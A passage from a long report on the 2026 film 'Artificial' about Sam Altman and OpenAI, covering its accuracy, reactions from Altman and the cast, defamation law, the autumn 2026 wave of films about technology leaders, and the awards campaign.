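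Rich's purpose is another reason for caution. He told il Giornale that he first tried to raise the alarm about AI in Time, The New Yorker and podcasts, and turned to an emotional story when that didn't work. A writer who wants to alarm people has a motive to choose the more alarming version when the evidence is unclear.

Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, argued in *Trailer for Altman biopic misses the real drama* (2026) that turning a great start-up drama into a James Bond film without Bond was "inherently less interesting than reality". Neon had released the trailer on the day OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Albergotti thought the coincidence showed both the company's extraordinary achievements and its terrible public image. His judgement rests on a trailer, and critics who saw the whole film found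 more in it than villainy. His objection is still fair, because the facts about OpenAI are usually dramatic without embellishment.

Stern (2026), in *Sam Altman Reacts to Andrew Garfield's 'Artificial' Imitation*, reports a smaller complaint from Altman, who pointed out one detail the film gets wrong.

### What viewers remember

Psychologists have tested whether people remember errors like these. In *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning*, Andrew Butler and colleagues (2009) had students read accurate texts about historical subjects and watch clips from feature films about the same subjects. Each clip matched the text on some facts and contradicted it on at least one. A week later, the students took a test on the content of the texts.

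Students recalled about 50 per cent more of the facts that a clip showed correctly than they did after reading the text alone. When a clip contradicted the text, they often gave the clip's version, up to half the time in some conditions, even though they had read the correct version and the test was about the text.

Butler's team also found that warning students in general terms that films about history can be inaccurate did little good, while telling them exactly what a particular clip had got wrong removed most of the effect. A caption at the start of *Artificial* saying that the film-makers have changed some events would be a general warning.

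The experiment used short clips and students who expected a test, so its percentages won't transfer directly to cinema audiences at Christmas. It probably understates the problem in one way, because every student had read an accurate account, and most people who see *Artificial* will not have read one about OpenAI. The experiment measured memory for facts, so it doesn't show whether viewers would adopt a film's judgement of who was to blame.

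Mann's review shows how easily a viewer can accept the script as history. He was astonished by the pessimism about AGI in the Google meeting, and added in brackets, "I'm assuming the script is reflecting the history". He also put Hinton's estimate of a hundred years from the film in his headline. Mann acknowledged his assumption, but to correct it he would have needed to know that Hinton's real estimate was 2070.

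## What Altman and the others portrayed have said

Altman had seen only a trailer when he first discussed *Artificial* in public. He said so in an interview that Vanity Fair had published by 5 October 2026, the day of the world premiere. The trailer was presumably the September teaser, because he complained about a scene in it.

Altman thought Garfield had "nailed" his "quirky mannerisms" and said, "He did walk like me," as quoted in AsiaOne's *Sam Altman found it 'really weird' seeing Andrew Garfield portray him* (2026). He found it "really weird" to come across a man in the street who was dressed as him, carried the same backpack and moved the same way.

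He was less impressed by what the trailer suggested about the film. He didn't think the film-makers were "going for accuracy", and said the result might be good as a movie but not as "an accurate depiction". According to Stern, he allowed one exception, the walk. Mark Zuckerberg responded similarly to *The Social Network* in 2010, telling an audience of young entrepreneurs that the film had got his shirts and fleeces right. Conceding a trivial detail is a good-humoured way to dismiss the rest without arguing about particular scenes.

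Altman was blunter with the business channel CNBC, saying that *Artificial* "looks like an awful movie", though he appreciated and supported people's creativity, according to Sottile's (2026) CNN story, *Hollywood turns on big tech*. Sottile writes only that Altman spoke to CNBC "recently", so it is unclear which interview came first, and the milder remarks in Vanity Fair don't show that he had warmed to the film.

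He specifically corrected only one thing, the armed compound in the teaser. "There's no bunker with firearms on the wall," he said. But he admitted to a "survivalist mindset" and said his ranch could survive off-grid.

In 2016 Altman told Tad Friend of The New Yorker that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land at Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to. In 2025 he told the comedian Theo Von that he had reinforced concrete basements but nothing he would call a bunker. The scene therefore seems to exaggerate his real preparations for disaster, though he may well be right about the walls.

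Altman told Vanity Fair that the film didn't bother him because it wasn't meant to be accurate. Guadagnino and Rich, however, have both said that they were trying to be accurate.

The remarks that other outlets picked up from the two interviews do not address the film's main accusation, that Altman lies to and manipulates the people around him. He had already denied under oath in May that he was dishonest, and a teaser contained little new for him to answer.

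Altman also went a little further than his remark about Bezos in denying any part in Amazon's withdrawal. Asked whether he or anyone acting for him had spoken to Amazon about the film, he replied, "I did not, and I don't know of anyone else who did." His answer about other people covers only what he knows, so someone at OpenAI could have complained without telling him.

A month earlier, on the day the teaser came out, Altman's younger brother Jack, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, wrote on X that he would "love nothing more than a feature length film making fun of my brother". According to *Sam Altman's Brother Shares Blunt Reaction to Andrew Garfield in 'Artificial' Trailer* (Ray, 2026), he was joking, and the teaser had not won him over.

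### Did Altman and Garfield wave to each other?

Altman's story about the man with the backpack started an argument that was still going on in late November. Both men agree that the crew filmed outside Altman's San Francisco home, which would have been in the summer of 2025.

In Altman's version, he had ignored notices on his street about filming. Walking to get coffee one morning, he saw the cameras and his double, Garfield, and for a moment felt he was in "some weird glitch of the simulation". Then he realised what was happening. "We waved and went on," he said. The two never spoke, and Altman did not see Garfield again.

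Garfield first denied Altman's claim that they had met during filming in a question-and-answer session after the New York premiere on 5 October. "If that happened, I must have blacked out," he said (Stern, 2026, *Andrew Garfield Disputes Sam Altman's Claim That They Met While Filming 'Artificial'*). He said the crew had not seen Altman on the day Altman described.

Garfield gave a longer account to GQ, which Welch (2026) reported on 4 November in *Andrew Garfield Disputes Sam Altman's Story About Meeting on 'Artificial' Set*. Garfield said he had replayed Altman's interview several times because it confused him. He said he had never seen Altman in real life and had never waved at him. The crew had heard that Altman was not at home, and Garfield thought he had seen one security guard. He suggested that Altman "maybe mistook someone else for me".

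An OpenAI representative then told GQ that Altman had been at home during the filming and had waved at Garfield, according to The A.V. Club's *Andrew Garfield and Sam Altman can't agree on whether they've met*. On 19 November Vanity Fair published another denial from Garfield, who said he had been "*really* looking out for him" that day and had checked the windows of the house and every passing car with tinted glass. Monica Barbaro, who plays Murati, doubted that Altman had been there and said his story "feels textbook to me". The A.V. Club took this as a reference to Altman's reputation for deceiving people.

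Altman's story about a wave has drawn interest mainly because of his reputation for dishonesty. In *Andrew Garfield Says Sam Altman Straight Up Lied About Meeting Him*, Landymore (2026) wrote that "someone is clearly lying here" and guessed it was Altman, citing The New Yorker's reporting about his honesty. But "lied" is Landymore's word, and Garfield told GQ that the story confused him and offered an innocent explanation.

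Altman is at least as likely to have been mistaken as to have lied. He was describing a few seconds from more than a year earlier, and he had since watched Garfield imitate him in the trailer, which could have sharpened his memory of the walk. Film crews often use stand-ins while they set up a shot, and may dress a double in the actor's costume. Altman could have waved to one of them and later assumed it was Garfield.

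The two accounts also conflict less than the headlines suggest. Altman says he was on foot, while Garfield was watching the house and the cars. Security staff might tell a film crew that their employer is out even if he is home. Altman also told Vanity Fair, "I waved at him that one time and that was it," and OpenAI's representative also claimed only that he had waved. If Garfield did not notice the wave, both men could be telling the truth about everything except Altman's "we". However, Garfield had studied Altman closely and was looking for him, so he was more likely than most people to recognise him.

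Altman would have gained very little by lying. The story is friendly to Garfield, and a street full of people with cameras could have contradicted it. Altman's reputation is a reason to check what he says, but we can't tell from it where he was on a particular morning.

Records could settle the question. The production's daily paperwork should show the date and hours of the shoot and whether a double was working. Altman's calendar or phone might show where he was at the time. Unused footage or a security camera could have recorded the wave, though home systems usually delete recordings after a few weeks. The guard Garfield saw could also be asked. Neither side is known to have produced any of this evidence.

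### Musk, Sutskever and the others

The main reports on Altman's reaction don't quote anyone else the film portrays, including Musk, Sutskever, Murati, Brockman, Hinton, Amodei, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. OpenAI's message to GQ was about the wave and did not discuss how the film portrays the company.

Before the premiere, several of the people portrayed described the real events of 2023 under oath. Their testimony can be used to check the film's accuracy, but it does not show what they think of the film. Sutskever, whom most critics consider its hero, could have as many objections as Altman.

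### What American law allows

Film-makers in the United States do not need a living person's permission to make a drama about them. The person can sue for defamation if the film makes a false statement of fact that damages their reputation, but a public figure must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it and published it anyway. The evidence must be clear and convincing, and whether they acted out of spite is irrelevant. The Supreme Court set this standard for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and extended it to other public figures three years later. Altman and Musk are plainly public figures. The former directors are much less famous, but a court would probably treat them as public figures in a case about the firing because they took a leading part in it.

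The closest precedent for a drama like *Artificial* is *de Havilland v. FX Networks*, which a California appeals court decided in 2018. The actress Olivia de Havilland, then 101, had sued over *Feud*, a television series in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her. Nobody had asked for her consent. She objected to an invented interview and to a scene in which her character calls her sister a "bitch". She argued that FX had exploited her likeness and put her in a false light. A false light claim is similar to defamation but concerns misleading portrayals.

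The court threw the case out before trial. It held that the constitutional protection of free speech covers realistic dramas about real people, whether or not the makers pay them or get their approval. The judges wrote that a person portrayed in one "does not own history" and has no right to veto the portrayal. They found the disputed scenes not offensive enough to support her claim, partly because she had publicly called her sister a "dragon lady". They also held that knowingly writing fiction is not in itself actual malice, because dramas of this kind include invented material. She would have had to show that FX meant viewers to take something defamatory as fact, or recklessly ignored the risk that they would. The California and US supreme courts both declined to hear her appeal.

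Some film-makers have had more trouble defending their portrayals of real people. The former prosecutor Linda Fairstein sued Netflix over *When They See Us* (2019), a series about five teenagers wrongly convicted of a rape in Central Park. In 2023 a federal judge ruled that a jury could find actual malice in five scenes, citing evidence that the writers had attributed decisions and opinions to Fairstein that were not hers in order to make her the villain. They settled in 2024, shortly before the trial. Fairstein received no money, but Netflix gave $1 million to a charity for wrongly convicted prisoners and moved a notice about invented scenes to the start of each episode.

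*Artificial* also seems to show Altman leading the "Feel the AGI!" chant, which someone else led in reality. That is unlikely to matter in court, since leading a silly chant would hardly damage his reputation. An accusation of lying could damage it, but a case over that accusation would be hard to win. The trial testimony of Sutskever, McCauley and Murati was public months before the premiere, so the film-makers had good grounds for believing the accusation. Guadagnino's claim to have avoided fiction might make it slightly harder to argue that viewers would expect invention, but the lawyers' checks he described would help to show that nobody was reckless.

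A lawsuit would also carry practical risks for Altman. The publicity would help sell tickets to the film, and Neon's lawyers could question him under oath about every alleged falsehood and demand internal documents, such as the evidence behind the WilmerHale review. California lets defendants ask for early dismissal of suits over speech on public issues, and a claimant who loses at that stage usually pays the defendant's legal costs.

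No lawsuit or legal threat over *Artificial* is publicly known. Once the film opens in Britain in January, English law would be somewhat more favourable to Altman than American law. He would have to prove serious harm to his reputation but not actual malice, and the film-makers would have to prove that a damaging statement was true or rely on another defence. However, unless the defendant was based in Britain, an English court would hear the claim only if England were clearly the most appropriate place to bring it. That would be difficult to argue, because the film is about an American company and would have opened in the United States first.

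## Other films about technology leaders in autumn 2026

American distributors scheduled four films about well-known technology leaders within eleven weeks of one another in autumn 2026, and *Artificial* is the last of them. Journalists were calling this a trend before most of the films had opened. Pandey (2026) wrote in *Silicon Valley's horror shows* that "Hollywood's hottest villain right now is the tech billionaire." Monica Castillo went further in The A.V. Club's *Hollywood's finally ready to show the true face of tech villains*, saying that few prominent figures in the technology industry would now escape a critical film.

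| Film | American opening | Kind | Subject | Earliest known work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Social Reckoning* | 9 October | Drama | Mark Zuckerberg and the 2021 leak of Facebook's internal documents | Aaron Sorkin was writing it by April 2024 |
| *Musk* | 9 October in four cinemas, 16 October nationwide | Documentary | Elon Musk | Before March 2023 |
| *You Can See Everything* | 16 October | Documentary | Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos | Spring 2023 |
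| *Artificial* | 25 December | Drama | Sam Altman and OpenAI | Script in circulation by mid-2025 |

The four films are a small share of the several hundred released in American cinemas each year, and none of them is about Jeff Bezos, Satya Nadella or the heads of Google, Apple and Nvidia. Some critics list more films because they include other kinds of powerful men. Yorke, for example, groups *Artificial* and *The Social Reckoning* with *Ink*, which is about the tabloid press, and *Primetime*, but neither *Ink* nor *Primetime* is about a technology company.

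Holmes also fits awkwardly into this wave. The other three films are about men who still run their companies, whereas a jury convicted her in 2022 of defrauding investors in Theranos, which had already collapsed. The comedian Nathan Fielder and his co-director, Lance Oppenheim, follow her in the weeks before she went to prison in May 2023, and the distributor, A24, describes their film as a "three-year journey into the abyss". In *How ‘You Can See Everything’ Exacts Hollywood’s Revenge on Big Tech*, Zeitchik (2026) concedes that Holmes matters less today than the other films' subjects, though he thinks she embodies an attitude that still dominates Silicon Valley.

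"Hollywood" is also a loose description, since Sony, which released *The Social Reckoning*, is the only major studio to have opened one of the four films in American cinemas. The independents Bleecker Street, A24 and Neon released the other three there. Several larger companies had turned down *Artificial* before it found a distributor.

### *The Social Reckoning*

Sorkin, who wrote *The Social Network*, also wrote and directed this film about Facebook. Its heroine is Frances Haugen (Mikey Madison), a data engineer on a team that studied the platform's effect on elections and public life. She copies thousands of internal documents and passes them to Jeff Horwitz (Jeremy Allen White), a reporter at The Wall Street Journal. Jeremy Strong plays Zuckerberg.

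Sorkin's case against Facebook is about the algorithm that chooses what users see. The company changed it to promote posts that people were likely to share, which tended to be divisive. In the film, Haugen's team shows Zuckerberg its findings, but he rejects the proposed changes and ends the meeting early. Sorkin then connects Facebook to the growth of far-right groups and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In NPR's *Aaron Sorkin warns of Facebook's recklessness in 'The Social Reckoning'* (2026), Sorkin said Zuckerberg was supposed to balance growth against safety, but "he's abandoned the safety part, and it's just about growth".

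Critics describe much the same argument in *Artificial*. Both films have an insider who objects, but Sutskever loses, while Haugen gets her documents out and testifies to the Senate.

Reviews were mixed. Fox News' *'The Social Reckoning' gets mixed reviews from critics on both sides* reported a Rotten Tomatoes score of 59 per cent and harsh criticism from left and right. The score later settled at 54 per cent, based on 277 reviews. The A.V. Club found Strong's Zuckerberg "relatively one-note", so absorbed in success that other people barely interest him. Audiences leaving the cinema gave the film an average grade of B–, compared with B+ for *The Social Network*.

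The film about a Facebook whistleblower sold few tickets. Associated Press' *The movie about a Facebook whistleblower who leaked incriminating details disappoints* (2026) gave an opening estimate of $5.5 million from 2,606 cinemas. The final figure was nearer $5 million, or about $1,900 per cinema, compared with $22 million for the opening of *The Social Network* in 2010. The new film has taken $18.3 million worldwide, of which cinemas keep roughly half. It cost between $30 million and $42 million to make.

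McGowan (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg gets the last laugh as ‘The Social Reckoning’ flops*, pointed out that the culture, the politics and Facebook itself had all changed since 2010. A hurricane on the Gulf coast also kept some people at home on the opening weekend, but it can't explain why takings fell by 73 per cent on the second. People who had only put off their visit would have gone then, so the reviews and word of mouth probably did more damage than the weather.

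Coverage of the release quotes no reply from Zuckerberg. Sony tried to provoke one with an advertisement on Instagram, which his company owns, promising that he would love the film. Its punchline was "Instagram doesn't fact check most ads. Why should we?" (McGowan, 2026, *‘Mark Zuckerberg will love The Social Reckoning’*). Haugen discussed the film and what she sees as Facebook's growing fragility with Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’*. She said that people could still "change a lot of things" despite Silicon Valley's power. Madison, who plays her, sounded less satisfied, telling an interviewer she hoped in future to "authentically and faithfully represent a real person".

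### *Musk*

Alex Gibney's documentary lasts nearly four hours, with a ten-minute interval. Gibney, who won an Oscar for a film about American torture in Afghanistan, interviewed Musk's former wife Justine, the Tesla co-founder Martin Eberhard and Geoffrey Hinton, who is also a character in *Artificial*. Musk did not take part, so Gibney used a deliberately uncanny animated double, made partly with AI and matched to real recordings of Musk's voice.

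Gibney examines how Musk acquired his power and what he does with it. Zeitchik admired the film's detail on surveillance and on Musk's alleged ability to interfere with elections. The election material is also the film's weakest part. The radio journalist Bobby Allyn wrote in his review that Gibney "does dabble in conspiratorial thinking" when he connects Musk's satellite network to the 2024 presidential election, a claim that election officials had repeatedly debunked.

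Critics liked *Musk* far more than *The Social Reckoning*. *Musk* has 95 per cent on Rotten Tomatoes, from 84 reviews, and in November it won a Critics' Choice award for best biographical documentary. The socialist magazine Jacobin was an exception. Its reviewer, a self-described Musk hater, was fed up with the film long before the end.

Musk called the film "a hit piece" in March 2023, just after Gibney announced it. Gibney replied, "How would you know?" After the premiere, Musk called it "a hit piece that misses", and one of his lawyers threatened to sue for defamation over a claim about lasers. Zeitchik wrote that X, TikTok, Meta and YouTube refused advertisements for the film at first, though Meta and YouTube later accepted them. TikTok then suspended the film's account for two days as the film opened nationwide, and blamed an error.

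Early box-office reports about *Musk* were misleading. In Marketplace's *Hollywood is releasing a slew of tech films* (2026), Nicole Sperling of The New York Times said on 19 October that the film had "started off very strong". It had taken $69,321 from only four cinemas in its first weekend, an excellent average of about $17,000 each. Bleecker Street then expanded it to 472 cinemas, but a week later it was down to 63. Its American total is $759,658, so the nationwide run brought in less than $1,500 per cinema. Its four-hour length did not help, since a cinema can show it only about half as often as an ordinary film.

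Many more people may see *Musk* at home, as HBO is due to show it in January. HBO's new owner, Skydance, has promised to go ahead even though Elon Musk has invested $1 billion in the company. Universal will open the film in British cinemas on 15 January 2027.

### A trend, or four projects that finished together?

Siegler (2026), in *Tech CEOs*, considered whether the films reflected spreading hostility to technology companies or were a coincidence. Hollywood has often released similar films at the same time by chance, such as the volcano films *Dante's Peak* and *Volcano* in 1997. But Siegler thought four films, all with technology leaders as antagonists, were harder to dismiss as coincidence than two.

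The four projects began separately over several years, which suggests that their arrival in autumn 2026 is a coincidence. Gibney was months into production in March 2023, so he probably started around the time Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Fielder and Oppenheim had to film Holmes before she went to prison. Sorkin had talked about a second Facebook film since 2019, and in 2024 he said he blamed the company for the Capitol attack. Rich can't have written a script about Altman's firing before November 2023.

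The release dates are also partly due to chance. Distributors like to open serious films in the autumn, when awards voters are paying attention, so unrelated films come out close together. If Amazon had kept *Artificial* and released it in 2027 as planned, autumn 2026 would have had one drama and two documentaries about technology leaders, and probably fewer articles about a wave of such films.

There is some evidence that studios were becoming more willing to consider films about technology leaders. The trade press reported *Artificial* and Sorkin's film within about three weeks of each other in June 2025, just after HBO showed *Mountainhead*, a satire about technology billionaires. Both scripts had been in progress for some time, so the writers were not following one another, but executives at Amazon and Sony evidently thought the subject could sell.

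#### What the polls show

Most of the fall in Americans' opinion of the technology industry came before anyone is known to have started work on *Musk*, *You Can See Everything* or *Artificial*. Polls show a slower change than the historian Margaret O'Mara suggested when she told Pandey, "When you fall out of love, you fall out of love fast." The Pew Research Center found that 71 per cent of Americans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country in 2015, and 50 per cent in 2019. Gallup, which asked about companies such as Amazon, Facebook and Google, recorded favourable views from 46 per cent in August 2019 and 34 per cent in early 2021.

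Opinion of AI changed later and more suddenly. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, Pew found that 38 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The figure rose to 52 per cent by August 2023 and was still 50 per cent in June 2025, when only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In March 2026 an NBC News poll of registered voters found that 46 per cent had negative feelings about AI and 26 per cent had positive ones.

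*Artificial* is the only one of the four films that is mainly about AI, and the only one whose origins fit these figures. Rich wrote it after the jump in concern, although he had worried about AI for years. *Musk* and the Holmes film were already under way when most of the change took place. Public distrust can explain why distributors expected an audience for these films, but not why the films arrived in the same autumn.

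#### Revenge, or anger at the rich

Zeitchik sees the films as revenge by storytellers on an industry whose AI threatens their jobs. That explanation fits *Artificial* reasonably well, but neither Theranos's blood tests nor Facebook's algorithm replaces screenwriters. It also fits poorly with Gibney's use of AI to make part of his film.

Another possibility is that audiences and film-makers are angry at the rich in general. *This Fall at the Movies, It's Time to Eat the Rich* (Blake, 2026) includes *The Uprising*, in which Garfield plays a leader of the English Peasants' Revolt of 1381. That anger isn't about technology, but technology founders would be obvious targets because they are now among the richest people in the world. This explains *Musk*, a film about one man's power, better than it explains *The Social Reckoning*, where much of the argument is about how a product works. Guadagnino's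 complaints about an oligarchy also fit Blake's account, but Rich's fear of the technology does not.

### Earlier films, and whether 2026 was different

Castillo's history of the genre runs from admiration to contempt. It starts with *Pirates of Silicon Valley* (1999), a television film that portrays Steve Jobs and Bill Gates as brilliant and basically benevolent. She then describes "breathless biopics" about Jobs and says that David Fincher's *The Social Network* finally found something darker. But Fincher's film came out in 2010, before both of the Jobs films she names, *Jobs* (2013) and *Steve Jobs* (2015), so film-makers went back to admiring a founder after he had criticised one.

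*Steve Jobs* isn't especially breathless either. Sorkin's script has Jobs deny that he is his daughter's father and humiliate the colleagues who helped make him rich, though it softens towards him at the end. Gibney made a damning documentary about Holmes, *The Inventor*, in 2019. Three television dramas about discredited founders premiered in the United States within three weeks of one another in February and March 2022: *Super Pumped* (Uber), *The Dropout* (Theranos) and *WeCrashed* (the office-rental company WeWork). They were closer together than the 2026 films.

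Most of the people in those series had already lost their companies. By 2025, film-makers were targeting leaders who were still in charge, although *Mountainhead* used invented characters. Jesse Armstrong, who created *Succession*, put three billionaires and a less wealthy friend in a mountain lodge while one man's AI tools filled the world with convincing fakes and set off riots. Jason Schwartzman played the friend before he joined *Artificial*. The autumn's films are bolder because they name Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman, who control many of the platforms where films advertise and have the money to sue.

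### Do these films make their villains attractive?

A film can condemn a man and still make people want to be him, as *Wall Street* (1987) did with its crooked hero, Gordon Gekko. Its screenwriter, Stanley Weiser, later complained that young men kept telling him they had gone into finance because of Gekko. Founders have the same appeal, which Sperling explained to Marketplace by asking, "who doesn't want to be a billionaire?"

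Altman made the argument himself in July 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that he had hoped *Oppenheimer* would inspire children to become physicists, but that it had missed the mark. He added, "i think the social network managed to do this for startup founders." Altman was one of the most influential investors in start-ups, and he credited Fincher and Sorkin's film with inspiring founders even though it is about a lonely young man who betrays his friend. Siegler wondered whether Sorkin was directing the new film partly to atone for the first one.

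This evidence is anecdotal. People who loved *The Social Network* may already have wanted to start companies, and nobody knows how many did so because of the film. But they could easily have admired Jesse Eisenberg's Zuckerberg, who is quick, funny and usually the cleverest person in the scene.

Sorkin removed most of that in *The Social Reckoning*. Eisenberg declined to return because, according to Sorkin, he no longer wanted people to confuse him with Zuckerberg. Strong plays Zuckerberg as a stiff, remote executive, and Haugen and Horwitz are the sympathetic characters. Few viewers will want to be like this Zuckerberg, but several critics found him dull, and a dull villain makes a film harder to sell. Gibney's *Musk* carries less risk because a documentary can cut from a boast to the person it harmed.

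*Artificial* runs the greatest risk of glamorizing its subject, because Altman has to be charming for Sutskever to have a reason to follow him. The Verge, as quoted by Pandey, described Garfield's Altman as a "manipulative, power-hungry psychopath", but a character can be both charming and manipulative, as Gekko was.

### How many people wanted to watch

Chow (2026) suggested in *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian* that the new films could damage the tech industry's AI ambitions or backfire on Hollywood. Ticket sales so far are too small for either to happen, except through publicity or later viewing at home.

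The documentaries about AI that came out earlier in 2026 drew small audiences too. The largest was *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which Focus Features released on 27 March after a premiere at Sundance. Daniel Roher, who had won an Oscar for *Navalny*, made it with Charlie Tyrell. Roher was about to become a father, and he asked experts who fear AI and people who are building it what sort of world his child would live in. His interviewees included Altman, Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Critics found the film balanced, and 86 per cent of 57 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes were favourable. It took $1.3 million at the box office, or roughly 110,000 tickets at $12 each.

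Adam Bhala Lough's *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, which opened in New York in January, had a much smaller release. After failing to get an interview with Altman, Lough had a chatbot built to imitate him and called it Sambot. Lough's lawyers advised him to delete it because Altman might sue over the use of his likeness, and Sambot asked for its own lawyers. The film received few reviews, most of them good. Seitz, in *Deepfaking Sam Altman AI Film Review*, found it earnest and curious but padded, and doubted that an experienced director could have missed the legal problem beforehand.

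Documentaries rarely fill cinemas, and many viewers wait until they can watch at home, so these figures don't show that people are indifferent to AI. Netflix said 38 million households watched *The Social Dilemma*, its 2020 documentary about the harm done by social media, within four weeks, though at the time it counted anyone who watched for two minutes.

Disliking a technology leader doesn't make people buy a ticket either. In a Pew survey from early 2025, 67 per cent of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of Zuckerberg and 54 per cent of Musk, yet the films about them did badly in cinemas. *The Social Reckoning* is the closest guide to the prospects of *Artificial*, because it is also a drama with well-known actors and a similar budget. *Artificial* has had much better reviews, which should help. But critics also preferred *Musk* and *The AI Doc* to *The Social Reckoning*, and those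 two documentaries together took less in their whole American runs than it took in its first weekend.

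## Garfield's performance and the awards season

### How Garfield prepared

To play Altman, Andrew Garfield spent "two to three months" watching and listening to footage and used his imagination for the rest, according to Film-News' *Artificial star Andrew Garfield tells what he really thinks about Sam Altman*, which quotes him at the New York premiere. He never contacted Altman, who has given enough interviews for an actor to study him at length.

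Garfield's first impression of Altman, from watching him testify to Congress, was that he was honest, transparent and "incredibly charming". He liked that Altman was talking about regulation, and he wanted more people like him in power. Altman first testified to a Senate committee in May 2023, six months before he was fired. Garfield said he had since learned more about Altman, "like all of us".

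In the film, Sutskever also trusts Altman at first and later changes his mind. Garfield told his story while promoting the film, so he may have tidied it up, but it is a believable account of how he worked out the character. He had felt Altman's charm himself, so he knew what effect his performance had to have on an audience.

He also spoke of the "heavy responsibility" of playing a living person and said he felt great compassion for anyone in that position. But he thought the cast had a deeper responsibility to question the people "we are giving all of our autonomy, power, and data to". These aims conflict somewhat, because compassion for Altman would favour a gentler portrait than the one most critics describe.

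Garfield sounded mainly relieved in August, when he told Esquire UK "Thank God that's over," according to *Andrew Garfield Admits He Didn't Love Playing OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (DeFrank, 2026). He was talking about playing both Altman and Hank, his character in *After the Hunt*. He was grateful for such parts but did not love them, and said he preferred being "a cosy guy". His comments show that he considers the film's Altman an unpleasant man.

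### The walk, the mouth and the hand

Garfield doesn't look much like Altman, but Wales thought he "really nails his walk and mannerisms". Altman agreed about the walk, and so did at least one person who watched the filming in San Francisco.

In the November trailer, Garfield does something with his mouth while a cup of matcha dangles from his hand, a moment Lainey called "diabolical". Yorke also called Garfield "diabolical" and thought he had never been better. In The A.V. Club, Castillo singled out the close-up of Garfield's hand as he embraces Sutskever.

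These gestures, such as holding a drink or hugging a new colleague, are not threatening in themselves. The menace comes from the timing, the camera and what the audience already suspects, so Guadagnino deserves some of the credit that critics give to Garfield. The sunlight helps too, because it makes Altman squint, which makes his face harder to read.

### Bond villain, salesman or blank

The A.V. Club says in its headline that Guadagnino makes Altman "a Bond villain". Castillo is less extreme in the review itself, where she calls him a "hypeman" and a "social gadfly", which suggests a very good salesman. The headline fits the armed compound in the teaser better than Altman hugging Sutskever.

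Wales saw Altman as a friendly man who slowly changes, which makes the character more human than a Bond villain. Screen International admired Garfield but found little insight in the script and thought Altman remained opaque.

By most accounts, Garfield's Altman never explains himself. He is opaque partly because the audience sees him through Sutskever, who is bad at reading people. Rich and Guadagnino may have chosen this deliberately, or they may have been avoiding a question they couldn't answer. Garfield has to make Altman likeable enough for a clever man to follow while leaving his motives uncertain. The reviews suggest that he makes Altman likeable enough, but critics disagree about whether the uncertainty is interesting.

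Viewers who remember Garfield as Eduardo Saverin, the friend whom Zuckerberg pushes out in *The Social Network*, may be inclined to trust him in this film. David Fincher thought Garfield too warm to play Zuckerberg, but he needs that warmth to play Altman, who gets his way by making people feel wanted. Critics have mostly used the earlier role to compare the two films or to point out that Garfield now plays the executive instead of the ousted friend. The earlier role probably also helps his performance, because an audience that already likes him is in much the same position as Sutskever.

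### Borisov's Sutskever

Wales expected everybody to talk about Garfield, although the film tells the story through Sutskever's eyes, and most of the publicity since then has focused on him. But by most accounts Yura Borisov, who plays Sutskever, has the larger part, and in some ways the harder one. Actors often show what a character is thinking by having him say one thing and mean another. Borisov can rarely do this because his character can't lie, and the character also says little about his feelings.

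Castillo described Sutskever's face as solemn, with "a jolt of impatient energy" beneath it that could break out at the wrong moment. She thought this explained his poor manners and lack of business sense. The same impatience makes him interrupt Hinton, leave Google and believe Altman, who promises him speed. Castillo thought Sutskever kept "a kind of innocence" throughout, which gave the performance its depth.

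Yorke called Borisov "fantastic" as a "doe-eyed ingenue", and Wales thought he was excellent. Artemyeva thought the character was a mere plot device, but she blamed the script more than the actor. She saw less behind Borisov's still face than Castillo did. Such a restrained performance relies on viewers to supply some of the feeling, which not all of them will do.

Borisov's best-known earlier role, Igor in *Anora*, was similar and earned him an Oscar nomination for best supporting actor. Igor is a hired heavy who spends much of the film watching other people shout. Borisov uses a similar stillness for nearly the opposite purpose in *Artificial*, because Igor understands people better than anyone around him and Sutskever understands them worse.

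### Who is the lead?

Neon is campaigning for Borisov as best actor, Garfield and Mark Rylance as best supporting actor, and Monica Barbaro as best supporting actress, according to a Variety report relayed by Фильм Про's *Юра Борисов — в главной категории* ("Yura Borisov in the main category"). By 6 October, the day after the world premiere, Neon was already planning to put Borisov forward, according to another Russian report, Kommersant's *Variety* (2026).

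The arrangement matches the story, which follows Sutskever, though Garfield is billed first. It also has a tactical advantage, because two leading men from the same film would compete for the same votes, and a famous actor with a large part often has a better chance in the supporting category. Awards writers call such a placement "category fraud" when they think a studio has gone too far. Neon has a reasonable defence, since most critics treat Sutskever as the central character.

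Actors in the Academy choose the nominees for the acting prizes, and each voter can decide whether a part is leading or supporting, regardless of the studio's advice. In 2021 Warner Bros. campaigned for LaKeith Stanfield as the lead in *Judas and the Black Messiah*, but voters nominated him as a supporting actor alongside his co-star Daniel Kaluuya, who won. If voters also moved Borisov from the category the studio chose, he and Garfield would compete for the same award.

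Garfield has two Oscar nominations and no wins, as Cierro (2026) pointed out in *Andrew Garfield pode finalmente vencer o Oscar com filme sobre a IA* the morning after the premiere. Both nominations were for leading roles, in *Hacksaw Ridge* and *tick, tick... BOOM!* The Academy did not nominate him for *The Social Network*.

### Prizes so far

*Artificial* won nothing from the first three major groups to announce their film prizes.

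| Date | Group | Best film | Leading performance | Supporting performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Gotham Awards | *The Invite* | John Malkovich, *Wild Horse Nine*; Julianne Moore, *The Debut* | Tom Courtenay, *Queen at Sea*; Penélope Cruz, *The Invite* |
| 1 December | New York Film Critics Circle (men's acting prizes) | *You Can See Everything* | John Turturro, *The Only Living Pickpocket in New York* | Antonio Banderas, *Tony* |
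| 2 December | National Board of Review (men's acting prizes) | *Project Hail Mary* | John Malkovich, *Wild Horse Nine* | Steve Buscemi, *Wild Horse Nine* |

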